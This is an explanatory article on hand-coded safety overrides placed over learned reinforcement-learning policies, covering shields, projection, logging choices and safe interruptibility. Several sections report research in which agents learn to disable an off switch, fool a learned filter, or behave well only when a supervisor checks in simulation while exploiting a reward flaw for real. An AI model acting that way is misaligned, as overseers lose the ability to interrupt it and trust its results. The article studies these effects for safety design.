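# Hand-Coded Overrides on Learned Safety Policies

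## What an override does to a learned policy

Many autonomous machines combine a learned policy with an override. The policy is a function, fitted to data or rewards, that maps what the system observes to an action or other output. The override is a rule outside the policy that blocks, changes or replaces that output while the system runs. Engineers often write the override by hand because a short rule is far easier to read and check than a neural network.

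A speed limiter on a self-driving car is a simple example of an override. Suppose a neural network sets the car's target speed and outputs 130 km/h on an open road. The limiter, set to 100 km/h, sends 100 to the engine instead. The 130 is the proposed action and the 100 is the executed action, which is the only one visible on the speedometer.

One line describes the whole arrangement:

executed action = F(state, proposed action)

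The state is the system's situation, such as the car's speed, the road and the traffic. F is the override. A safety filter is an override that changes the proposed action only when that action fails a safety check. The intervention rate is the share of steps, time or requests in which F changes the output. At a rate of zero, the system behaves as the policy alone would. If F ignores the proposal and issues its own command every time, the policy has no effect on the system's behaviour. Most working systems fall between these extremes, so both the policy and the override shape their behaviour.

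An "action" here can be a steering angle, a thruster command, a label on a photograph or a paragraph of text.

### Four forms of override

The first form, an action mask, removes forbidden actions before the policy makes its choice. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write it as a multiplication. Each permitted action gets a 1 and each forbidden action a 0. The mask multiplies the policy's probabilities by these numbers and rescales the results to sum to one. If a driver gives 0.5 to accelerating, 0.3 to holding speed and 0.2 to braking, and the mask forbids accelerating, then:

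hold = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, brake = 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4

If the mask forbids every action, a default policy takes over. F receives the policy's whole list of probabilities in this case, not a single proposal.

A clamp forces a number into a range. The speed limiter is a clamp with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100:

executed speed = min(max(130, 0), 100) = 100

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest action that passes the safety check. It matters when a limit ties several commands together. Take a robot with two motors that share a supply of 10 units of power, and a policy that proposes 8 for one motor and 6 for the other. The total is 4 units too high, and the nearest permitted pair, by straight-line distance, takes the excess equally from both:

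(8, 6) → (8 − 2, 6 − 2) = (6, 4)

With a separate limit on each motor, the same calculation reduces to two clamps.

The last form switches to a fallback, which is the action, controller or model that takes over when the policy's output is rejected:

executed action = proposed action if check(state, proposed action) = 1, otherwise fallback(state)

The fallback depends on the state alone, so its action need not resemble what the policy proposed. A car might brake hard when the policy had proposed a slight lane change. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that the literature uses two kinds of replacement, a random draw from the safe actions and a failsafe controller. The random draw requires a list of safe actions, which can take too long to compute when time is short and the situation is complicated. The failsafe controller is then the only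 practical choice.

Designers also combine these forms. The robot system in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first searches for a safe action close to the proposed one, using a fixed number of small corrective steps. If the search fails, a fallback policy acts instead. Both the safety check and the fallback are learned, so an override is not always entirely hand-written.

Some overrides are cruder than any safety filter. *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (Ashrov and Katz, 2023) defines an override rule as a condition on the network's input, a condition on its output, and an action that replaces the network's choice when both conditions hold. In a small example, a network with two inputs and two possible labels picks the second label for the input (1, 0). The override rule forces the first label instead whenever the first input exceeds the second. Its output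 condition is "true", so the rule applies whatever the network computed, even if the network's answer was correct.

Safety checks can reject safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish actions that are safe from those a check can verify as safe. The verified set is usually smaller, because a cautious check rejects any action it cannot prove safe. An intervention is therefore evidence that the policy proposed an action outside the verified set, but it does not establish that the action would have caused harm. A high intervention rate can come from an unsafe policy or an overly strict check.

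### Simplex and shielding

The fallback switch predates its use with neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, described a design called the Simplex architecture. The motivation came from factories, where plant managers refused useful software upgrades because a single bug could stop production. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a research department improved a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager kept the change out of the factory because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

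Simplex lets a new software module run under supervision. It divides the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those with damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. A trusted safety controller can take over from the new module when the plant leaves its proper bounds. The upgrade procedure also has a trial stage, in which the new module computes outputs from live inputs and the system monitors those outputs but does not use them. The new module takes control only after its outputs settle.

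Lui Sha returned to the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's doctoral dissertation (2008) summarised that paper's design as a switch between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. The new modules in the 1995 design were ordinary programs, and the safety controller had no effect on how programmers wrote them. But when a policy keeps learning while the override acts, the override affects what the policy learns.

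Shielding brought overrides of this kind into reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; presented at AAAI 2018) describes a shield computed before training begins from a precise statement of what must never happen and a rough model of how the surroundings can respond. The shield must enforce that statement while interfering as little as possible.

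The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield for this tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 99. From 94, they would bring it to 100, which the specification does not allow. The override has to act before the tank is full because the valve, once opened, cannot be closed for three seconds.

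The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the rough model. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres a second, a tank at 93 litres could reach 102 before the valve was free to close, and the shield would have permitted it.

A shield can come before the policy and give it a list of safe actions, which amounts to an action mask, or come after the policy and replace any proposed action that fails a check with a safe one. Aerospace researchers call the second arrangement run time assurance. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) sorts variants of run time assurance into Simplex switches and filters that make the smallest safe correction.

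### Reward, return and credit

To see how an override can change a policy, it helps to know what training does. In reinforcement learning the policy picks an action, the surroundings change, and the training program receives a number called the reward. The program's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Suppose a driver earns 1 point for each of two seconds of fast progress and then loses 10 for a near miss. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second:

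return = 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × (−10) = 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2

The total is negative, so some choice in those three seconds should become less likely, but it is hard to tell which one. Credit assignment is the task of working out which choices caused a good or bad result, so that learning changes the right ones. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961. The survey gives the example of a tiny world where the learner chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first action decides whether a reward arrives at the end. An algorithm that credited the last action would strengthen a choice that had made no difference.

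An override adds another possible cause of a reward. For example, the policy proposes 130 km/h, the limiter reduces it to 100, and the policy receives a positive reward because the car takes the bend comfortably. The reward results from driving at 100, but if the training program attaches it to the proposed 130, the policy becomes more likely to propose 130 on the next bend. The limiter also reduces proposals of 110, 130 and 200 to the same 100, so their results are indistinguishable, a problem known as action aliasing.

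Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to train a policy when the shield rejects its proposed action. The training program can penalize the proposal, or it can give the proposal the reward that the substitute action earned. Penalties discourage unsafe proposals but do not guarantee that the final policy makes none. Under the shared reward, an unsafe proposal carries no penalty, so the policy that earns the most reward may well make some. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with either method.

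### When the override is active

The effect on the policy therefore depends on when the override operates, and there are three arrangements.

In the first, the same override runs during training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* does this with a filter that passes or corrects every proposal in both phases. Because the policy trains on the consequences of each correction, it can learn strategies that trigger fewer corrections. It can also come to need the override to be safe or to succeed, which is called dependence. Dependence may be acceptable while the override is present and working, but it becomes a serious problem once somebody removes or replaces the override or moves the policy to another machine.

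Other designers use the override in training only. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter that corrects unsafe movements, then run the robot without it because a humanoid has little computing time to spare at each step and its sensors are noisy. The filter relies on a control barrier function, a number that measures how far the robot is from danger, and limits how quickly that number may fall. In a simple step-by-step version with a factor of 0.8, a robot with a margin of 5 metres must still have at least 4 metres after its next move. During training, the program also adjusts the reward according to the safety of the proposed action, since the filter alone would do little to teach the policy to propose safe actions. Once the filter is removed, the robot's safety depends on how well the policy has learned to stay within the limit.

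The remaining arrangement adds the override only after training has finished. Alshiekh and colleagues say a major advantage of placing a shield after the policy is that it works on a policy that no longer changes. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls this the simple option but warns that the policy may never internalise safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier control studies that raise a similar concern, that a policy trained without regard to its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions.

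An override added after training cannot have shaped the policy beneath it. If a driving policy proposes a speed of 130 on every straight road, and engineers fitted the limiter after training, the limiter did not cause this habit. The fault, if it is one, came from the training data, the reward or the training method.

A late override can still affect learning afterwards, by two routes.

An override can also affect later versions of a policy, because companies often train them on records from systems in use. Bista advises recording the executed action, since that is the one the surroundings responded to. If the policy proposes 130 km/h on a bend and the override limits the car to 100, a log of proposals alone would wrongly pair 130 with a smooth, safe bend. Recording only executed actions avoids this error, but the log then has no examples above the limit, so a new policy trained on it must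 extrapolate to those speeds. Recording both actions, and noting when the override stepped in, preserves the most information.

An override can also affect the learned policy through developers, who use results to decide which policy to keep, what to fix and when to stop training. Suppose two driving policies run behind the same speed limiter. One proposes an illegal speed once in 1,000 steps and the other 300 times, but neither car ever speeds. A developer who credits the policies with that record has no reason to prefer the first, and may ship the second if it is slightly quicker through town. This is masking (unrelated to action masks), in which a good result for the whole system hides a fault in the learned policy. The developer could have seen the difference by logging the intervention rate, which is how often the limiter overrides the policy.

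Three questions follow for any system that puts a rule on top of a learned policy. How does the override change what the policy learns? How can developers measure the policy separately, for instance by testing the same policy with and without the override (an on/off evaluation)? When does the whole system score well despite a bad policy?

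## How different learning algorithms respond when their actions are changed

Two reinforcement learning algorithms trained under the same override and on the same rewards can learn opposite policies, one that leaves the override alone and one that disables it. This happens because the algorithms calculate their estimates of future reward differently.

A warehouse robot has to carry a box through a corridor. Inside the corridor it can continue, which delivers the box and earns 10 points, or stop, which earns 0. An override replaces "continue" with "stop" half the time. Before entering, the robot can press a button that disables the override, but doing so loses 1 point. Walking straight in therefore earns 5 points on average, while pressing the button first always earns 10 − 1 = 9.

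Many learning algorithms keep a table of values. The entry Q(state, action) estimates the return from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the training program moves one entry towards a target:

new Q = old Q + α × (target − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. If α is 1 for an entry's first update, 1/2 for its second, 1/3 for its third and so on, the entry equals the average of its targets so far. To keep the sums short, every entry here starts at 0 and later rewards count in full.

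Suppose the log records executed actions. On the first trip the override does nothing, and the log entry is "continue, 10". On the second trip the policy proposes "continue", but the override substitutes "stop", so the log entry is "stop, 0".

Q(corridor, continue) = 0 + 1 × (10 − 0) = 10

Q(corridor, stop) = 0 + 1 × (0 − 0) = 0

Further trips leave both entries where they are. Walking in earns nothing by itself, so its value comes entirely from the corridor, and this is where the algorithms diverge. Q-learning uses the best entry in the next state:

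walk in: 0 + max(10, 0) = 10

press the button: −1 + 10 = 9

The usual form of SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the entry for the action that actually came next. That entry is 10 on half the trips and 0 on the other half:

walk in: 0 + (10 + 0) / 2 = 5

press the button: −1 + 10 = 9

The Q-learning robot walks in, and the SARSA robot presses the button. Q-learning earns less reward, 5 per trip compared with 9, because it values walking in at 10, which is too high while the override is on. This overestimate also keeps it from pressing the button. SARSA's choice depends on how often the override acts. If the override stops the robot on a share p of trips, walking in is worth 10 × (1 − p), so pressing the button earns more reward when p exceeds 0.1.

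Now let the log record the proposed action instead. The second trip becomes "continue, 0":

Q(corridor, continue) = 10 + 1/2 × (0 − 10) = 5

walk in: 0 + max(5, 0) = 5

Q-learning now presses the button too, although only one column of the log has changed.

### Adding the override to the decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, work out the general theory. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action. To this they add one function:

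P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the system executes action a, given policy π and state s

The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. In the corridor, P_A halves the policy's probability of "continue" and adds the other half to "stop". If P_A repeats the policy's probabilities, there is no override and the process is an ordinary Markov decision process. P_A can represent an action mask, a fallback switch, a worn motor, or errors from compressing a network. Because its input is the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

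A learning algorithm can get around an override in two ways. It can favour policies that steer towards states where the override is weaker, as the button-pressing robot does. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It can also favour policies that avoid triggering the override, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which the learner began producing actions that fooled a learned filter.

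They then ask what each algorithm converges to. Black-box policy search, which includes evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Because it doesn't evaluate individual steps, it optimises the policy and the override as one system, and both incentives apply. In the corridor, it would press the button because doing so earns a total reward of 9 instead of 5.

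Q-learning solves this equation, in which γ is the discount factor and s′ and a′ are the next state and action:

Q(s, a) = reward(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

P_A does not appear in it, so neither incentive arises, and the solution is the best policy for a world without the override, even though all the training data came from a world with one.

SARSA uses the value of one next action instead of the maximum over all next actions, and an override makes it unclear which action that should be. Virtual SARSA draws a fresh action from the policy, regardless of which action the system executes, and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical SARSA, the version in the corridor example, uses the executed action. It accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores the override at the current step, so it has the state incentive without the policy incentive.

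Empirical SARSA may also have no policy to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with three actions, where the override turns action 3 into action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. If the policy chooses action 3 with any probability below 1, action 3 has the highest value, at more than 2. If the policy always chooses action 3, the override applies and the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, which is less than the value of action 1. So no policy in this case always chooses the action that has the highest value under that policy.

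| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Policy it converges to | At the corridor entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box policy search | None; it compares total rewards | Best policy with the override in place | Presses the button |
| Q-learning | The best one available | Best policy without the override | Walks in |
| Virtual SARSA | One drawn from the policy | Best policy without the override | Walks in |
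| Empirical SARSA | The executed one | One that allows for later overrides, if it exists | Presses the button |

An earlier explanation, in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), divided the algorithms into off-policy ones, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy ones, which learn about the policy they follow. Q-learning is off-policy and SARSA is on-policy. Virtual SARSA doesn't fit this explanation, because it is on-policy but still ignores the override. The action in the update target better predicts how an algorithm responds to an override.

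The incentive labels are less secure than the convergence results because Langlois and Everitt derive them from causal diagrams, which the convergence proofs do not use. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, found in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that one such diagram can fit two systems with different incentives.

### Experiments in small worlds

Langlois and Everitt ran Q-learning, both forms of SARSA and an evolution strategy in several small simulated worlds. In one, the policy first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and chance reverses the choice 10% of the time. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives the policy a higher reward than completing the task properly (1 rather than 0 in simulation, and 3 rather than 2 in reality). The override is a supervisor that runs the policy in simulation whenever it reaches the real task. If the policy exploits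 the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the policy receives a reward of −3.

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual SARSA chose the real task and exploited the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept aborting. That policy averages −2.6 under the task's rules. Empirical SARSA chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploited the flaw there for an average of 0.6. The evolution strategy needed far more training data but found the policy with the highest reward. It chose the real task, behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, averaging 2.7, compared with 1.8 for a policy that never exploited the flaw.

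Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring algorithms may be preferable here, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is faulty. The evolution strategy's policy passes the supervisor's check every time even though the reward is still faulty, a clear case of masking.

Two other worlds came from Leike and colleagues. The off-switch world resembles the corridor. Half the time, one cell on the way to the goal halts the agent for the rest of the episode, but a button on a longer route disables the halt. In the whisky world, a flask on the path earns the agent 5 points. After drinking it, the agent takes random actions 90% of the time, which delays it on the way to gold worth 50 points. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid for the whisky world and biased the random moves away from the gold to make the lesson easier to learn.

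| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each algorithm behaved correctly in only one of the two worlds. Both worlds change the agent's actions, so an algorithm that ignores an off switch also ignores damage to itself. The table makes virtual SARSA's behavior in the off-switch world look more consistent than it was. Individual runs fluctuated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

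A last test used an override that favours the actions the policy makes unlikely. Three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The three table-based algorithms put all their probability on the best action, but under the override they averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to propose the worst action most of the time and averaged 0.55. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of choices that led to high reward. It split its proposals between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Its behaviour fits none of the four patterns, and they left it for future work, which is a sizeable gap because policy-gradient methods are widely used.

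### What the log should record

In the previous section, Bista advised recording the executed action. In the corridor, Q-learning trained this way learns a policy that does not account for the override. Recording the proposed action instead makes the override part of the environment, like a slippery floor, and Q-learning learns a policy that works around it.

A designer can use this to get the desired behavior in both gridworlds. If the log records executed actions for the off switch and proposed actions for the whisky, Q-learning leaves the switch alone and avoids the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the override depends on the policy's choice in the current state. It fails in the simulation task, where the supervisor judges the policy by what it does elsewhere.

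Krasowski and colleagues give the corresponding equations for overrides that replace unsafe actions. For the learner, a safe proposal keeps its usual reward and next states, while all unsafe proposals in a given state share the replacement's reward and next states. This is the same action aliasing seen with the speed limiter. Q-learning trained on a log of proposals does not learn to prefer the legal speed, and if it is trained on a log of executed actions instead, its table entries for illegal speeds keep their initial values.

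Krasowski and colleagues compare four kinds of training record: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for each intervention, the executed action, and the penalised proposal together with the executed action. The penalty breaks the tie between legal and illegal speeds. They also cite Gros and colleagues' finding that Q-learning needs no adjustment when the log records proposed actions. This is compatible with the corridor result, because Q-learning finds the best policy for the system with its override, and in the corridor that policy is to press the button.

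Their benchmark used a simulated drone and five neural-network algorithms, with ten runs of each. When the override replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, recording the proposed actions with a penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate. Recording the executed actions, alone or together with the penalised proposals, lowered the reward. These results are averages over quite different algorithms, and only one of the five, a deep Q-network, closely resembles the learner in the corridor. Recording executed actions was clearly harmful for PPO, an on-policy method designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. In continuous control, policy-gradient methods also have to account for how the override alters the gradient. The drone had no button for disabling its override, so the benchmark could not show whether the better-scoring records would also encourage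 a policy to disable it.

Some interruptions do not fit into the log's action column. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison describe a grid where a simulated human presses a red button and moves the learner away from its work area by remote control. If the log records those moves as the learner's own actions, Q-learning can treat them as it treats "stop" in the corridor. If the log shows only an unexplained change of position, the moves become part of the environment, and Q-learning can learn to prevent them. Riedl and Harrison propose letting the learner continue its work in a simulation during the interruption, so that it loses no reward.

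If an override acts mainly in the rain, deleting the interrupted trips from the log removes most of what the learner could have found out about rain.

### Safe interruptibility and its conditions

The result for Q-learning generalises one that Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner still wants the boxes brought in.

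They model the interruption as a temporary change of policy:

probability of action a = θ × I(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s)

An interruption is triggered in state s with probability I(s) and, once triggered, takes effect with probability θ. The learner then follows a substitute policy, π_INT, instead of its own policy, π. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, π approaches the best policy for a world where no interruption ever happens again. Q-learning meets this definition. Ordinary SARSA does not, but a small change makes it equivalent to virtual SARSA, which does.

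The proof requires finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. Learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace. Random exploration must fade out, yet the system must still execute every action in every state infinitely often, so θ must stay below 1 during training and rise to 1 only in the limit.

The last condition means the stop button must sometimes fail. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is θ = 1 − 1/√n, where n counts the visits to a state. After 100 visits, one press in ten still has no effect, and after 10,000 visits, one in a hundred. This may be tolerable in a simulator, but hardly on a robot that works near people.

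The corridor shows why the condition is needed. Suppose the override replaces "continue" every time. The log then never contains "continue" while the override is on, so the entry for that action stays at 0. The target for walking in becomes max(0, 0) = 0, compared with 9 for the button, so the agent learns to disable the override even when Q-learning uses executed actions. If the entry had started at 20, the agent would have walked in. The policy therefore depends on an arbitrary starting value when an override always blocks the same action, as many safety filters do with unsafe actions.

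Langlois and Everitt assume the same full coverage of executed actions in their theorems. They warn that the usual remedy of making a fixed share of proposals random does not guarantee this coverage, because the override can block the random proposals too. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) keeps the rule that θ starts below 1 and approaches it, and extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents learning together. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy search could be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's analysis suggests that black-box policy search cannot, because total reward always includes the effect of the override.

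An algorithm can also be indifferent to an override without being safe. In the off-switch world, the interruptions are meant to keep the robot from colliding with other workers. A robot trained with Q-learning does not disable the switch, but it keeps walking into the corridor, so the workers depend on the switch for as long as the robot operates.

### Neural networks in place of tables

The proofs cover tables that store a separate value for every state and action. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update for one state also changes the values for others, and the proofs don't guarantee where the network converges.

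The most direct evidence comes from Leike and colleagues, who trained two network-based learners in the off-switch world. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extended form of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on logging the action actually taken. When the interruption replaced a proposed move left with a move up, the update had to use "up", and the researchers changed their code to ensure this. They trained 20 runs of each learner for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter, so the result describes typical runs better than the full set.

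They also turned off one of Rainbow's standard features, the n-step return, which adds up the actual rewards from several steps before using the value estimates. With three-step returns, the learner soon avoided the whisky. The corridor example shows why. A two-step target for walking in includes the reward the robot actually received inside, 10 or 0, so it averages 5. Q-learning then learns to press the button even when the log records the executed actions. A developer who adds this common speed-up to a Q-learner can therefore remove its indifference to the override without changing the log.

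Shared parameters can also help. If the override always blocks "continue", a tabular algorithm learns nothing about that action, but a network may carry over the value of 10 from the nearly identical state where the override is off. Whether it does depends on the network and its training data, and has to be tested.

### Policies frozen before the override arrives

A frozen policy is no longer updated, so none of these differences can appear after the freeze. Orseau and Armstrong treat this as the easy case, where the policy is trained to its optimum before the interruptions are added. On Kenton and colleagues' account, too, the training process would adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the finished policy in general would not.

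A policy's response to an override still depends on its earlier training. If SARSA trained the warehouse robot under an emergency stop, the robot may already have learned to press the button, and it will carry that habit over to any new override with a button. A policy with a memory of recent steps can also change its behaviour during an episode without changing its parameters, if its training included interruptions to react to.

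A new override can also lead a frozen policy into situations that were absent from its training. Leike and colleagues tested a related weakness by moving a bridge over lava by one cell after training. Both learners' performance dropped sharply, to average returns of −72.5 and −78.5, and some policies ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. A filter that pushes a vehicle off its usual path can create the same kind of unfamiliar state, although this test involved no override.

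Once developers retrain the policy on logs from the system in use, the choice between proposed and executed actions matters again.

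## Projecting unsafe actions to the nearest safe one

The warehouse robot had only two actions in its corridor. A drone or a robot arm chooses forces and angles from a continuous range, and its override often projects an unsafe proposal onto the closest safe action. This changes the proposal as little as possible, but it can erase the information the training program uses to determine which way to adjust the policy.

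At every step, the override solves a small optimisation problem:

executed action = the action a that minimises ½ × ‖a − u‖², subject to s(x, a) ≤ 0

Here x is the state, u is the proposed action and ‖a − u‖ is the straight-line distance between u and another action a. The function s is zero or negative for safe actions and positive for unsafe ones. If u is safe, the smallest distance is zero and u goes through unchanged.

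Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, count an action as safe only if some sequence of actions can keep the system safe from then on. They also assume that the set of safe actions is convex, which means that a straight line between any two safe actions stays inside the set. Each proposed action then has exactly one closest safe action. When the limits are linear, such as a cap on total power, finding that action is a quadratic program, as Kasaura and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023), and standard software solves such programs quickly.

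### Two proposals with the same return

Suppose a small cart accepts a push of between 0 and 1 newton, and the return from a single push is highest at 0.5:

return = 1 − (executed push − 0.5)²

The override executes proposals of 1.2 and 5 as 1, so both earn 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Without the override, 1.2 would earn 0.51 and 5 would earn −19.25. Action aliasing hides that difference, as it did with the speed limiter.

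The missing slope harms learning more. Training usually changes a policy in small steps, in whichever direction raises the return. At a proposal of 0.9, the slope is −2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.8, so training lowers the proposal. At 1.2, the slope is zero because nearby proposals such as 1.1 also execute as 1. The policy therefore stays at 1.2 and earns 0.75, although a safe push of 0.5 would earn 1.

Random exploration can help if the policy's average proposal is close to the limit. If the policy draws its proposals at random with an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about a quarter of them fall below the limit. Those earn more than 0.75, so training shifts the policy towards them. With an average of 5 and the same standard deviation, a proposal would have to be more than 13 standard deviations below the average to fall below the limit, which practically never happens. Learning is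 therefore much harder from 5 than from 1.2, even though the two proposals earn the same.

### Which part of the gradient survives

With several commands, the gradient has one slope per command, and projection usually removes only part of it. The two motors from the first section share 10 units of power, and the override turned a proposal of (8, 6) into (6, 4). It also turns (7, 5) and (11, 9) into (6, 4).

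Suppose the gradient of the return at (6, 4) is (−3, −1). Both motors should use less power, the first one especially. To find out how the proposal should change, the training program multiplies this gradient by the projection's Jacobian, a table of how much each executed command moves when each proposed command moves. Here its rows are (½, −½) and (−½, ½):

first motor: ½ × (−3) − ½ × (−1) = −1

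second motor: −½ × (−3) + ½ × (−1) = 1

The result is (−1, 1), and the lost part is (−2, −2). The policy can still learn how to divide the 10 units between the motors, because shifting power from the first to the second is movement along the limit. It gets no signal that 10 units is too many, because reducing the total is movement at right angles to the limit.

A Jacobian like this is rank-deficient: its output varies in fewer directions than its input. Even more of the gradient is lost at corners. If the first motor also has its own limit of 5, the proposal (8, 6) becomes (5, 5), and so does every proposal close to it. All four entries of the Jacobian are then zero, so the whole gradient disappears. In one of Markgraf and colleagues' illustrations, a policy got stuck at this kind of corner.

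### Projection in the environment or in the policy

A designer can treat the projection as part of the policy or as part of its environment. The choice makes a difference in actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from taking an action in a given state.

In an environment-side override, the training program treats the projection as part of the world. The critic learns the value of proposed actions, and the algorithm needs no changes. In a policy-side override, the projection becomes the last layer of the policy network. The critic then learns the value of executed actions, and the program calculates slopes through the projection itself. For a deterministic policy, which makes one proposal per state, the two updates are:

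environment side: slope of the policy × slope of the critic at the proposed action

policy side: slope of the policy × slope of the projection × slope of the critic at the executed action

When the cart's policy proposes a push of 1.2, aliasing blocks the update with either critic. An accurate environment-side critic gives every proposed push above 1 the same value, 0.75, so its slope is zero. The policy-side critic has the correct slope at the executed push, −1, but the update multiplies it by the projection's slope (its Jacobian), which is zero.

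Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is still the same for both arrangements. With identical network parameters, both go from state to proposal to executed action to next state, so they produce the same behaviour and return. Any safe policy possible on the policy side is also possible on the environment side, because the policy can propose each safe action directly and the projection will not change it. The proof requires at least one safe action in every state and a projection that always returns the same action for the same proposal.

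The proof compares the best possible policies, which training in continuous spaces rarely finds. However, algorithms whose critic takes only the state as input make numerically identical updates throughout training, wherever the designer puts the projection. A2C, the policy-gradient method from the off-switch tests, is one of these algorithms.

For deterministic policies, Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm on the policy side. A neural-network critic seldom learns a perfectly flat region, and its error can leave enough slope to guide the policy back. The policy-side Jacobian has no such error because the program calculates it directly from the projection.

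They illustrated this with 50 policy updates in a single state of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Without an override, the policy reached the best action, which happened to be safe. The environment-side policy settled on proposing an unsafe action, and the projection of that action was not the best action either. The policy-side version made no progress at right angles to the limit.

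An imperfect critic is not reliable protection. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), environment-side aliasing sometimes stopped learning altogether on CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. Combining a penalty on the size of each correction with a critic trained on proposed actions solved the problem.

### Penalties and other remedies

The usual penalty is a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 1, the cart's two proposals no longer look alike:

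proposal 1.2: 0.75 − (1.2 − 1)² = 0.71

proposal 5: 0.75 − (5 − 1)² = −15.25

The slope is now −0.4 at 1.2 and −8 at 5, so training lowers both proposals, the worse one faster. A fixed penalty of 0.5 per intervention would give both proposals a value of 0.25 and leave the slope between them at zero.

In principle, the penalty need not reduce task performance, because a policy that proposes only safe actions is never penalized. If the best push for the task were 1.5 and the limit were 1, the policy could propose exactly 1 and do no worse under the limit. But a policy that explores at random around 1 exceeds the limit half the time, and a large penalty weight then pushes it further below the limit than the task requires.

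On the policy side, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the lost gradient, because the gradient must still pass through the projection. Earlier researchers instead added the distance directly to the policy's training loss. This per-step loss depends only on the current correction, and its gradient shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set, so it can bring a proposal to the edge but not inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second critic that estimates all the future penalties a proposal will lead to. In their illustration, it moved the policy into the interior of the safe set.

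Other remedies don't use the slope of the projection. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) uses the Frank-Wolfe method. For the cart, the critic's slope at the executed push of 1 points toward smaller pushes, and the smallest safe push is 0. The method moves part of the way from 1 to 0, say to 0.9, and trains the policy to output that value.

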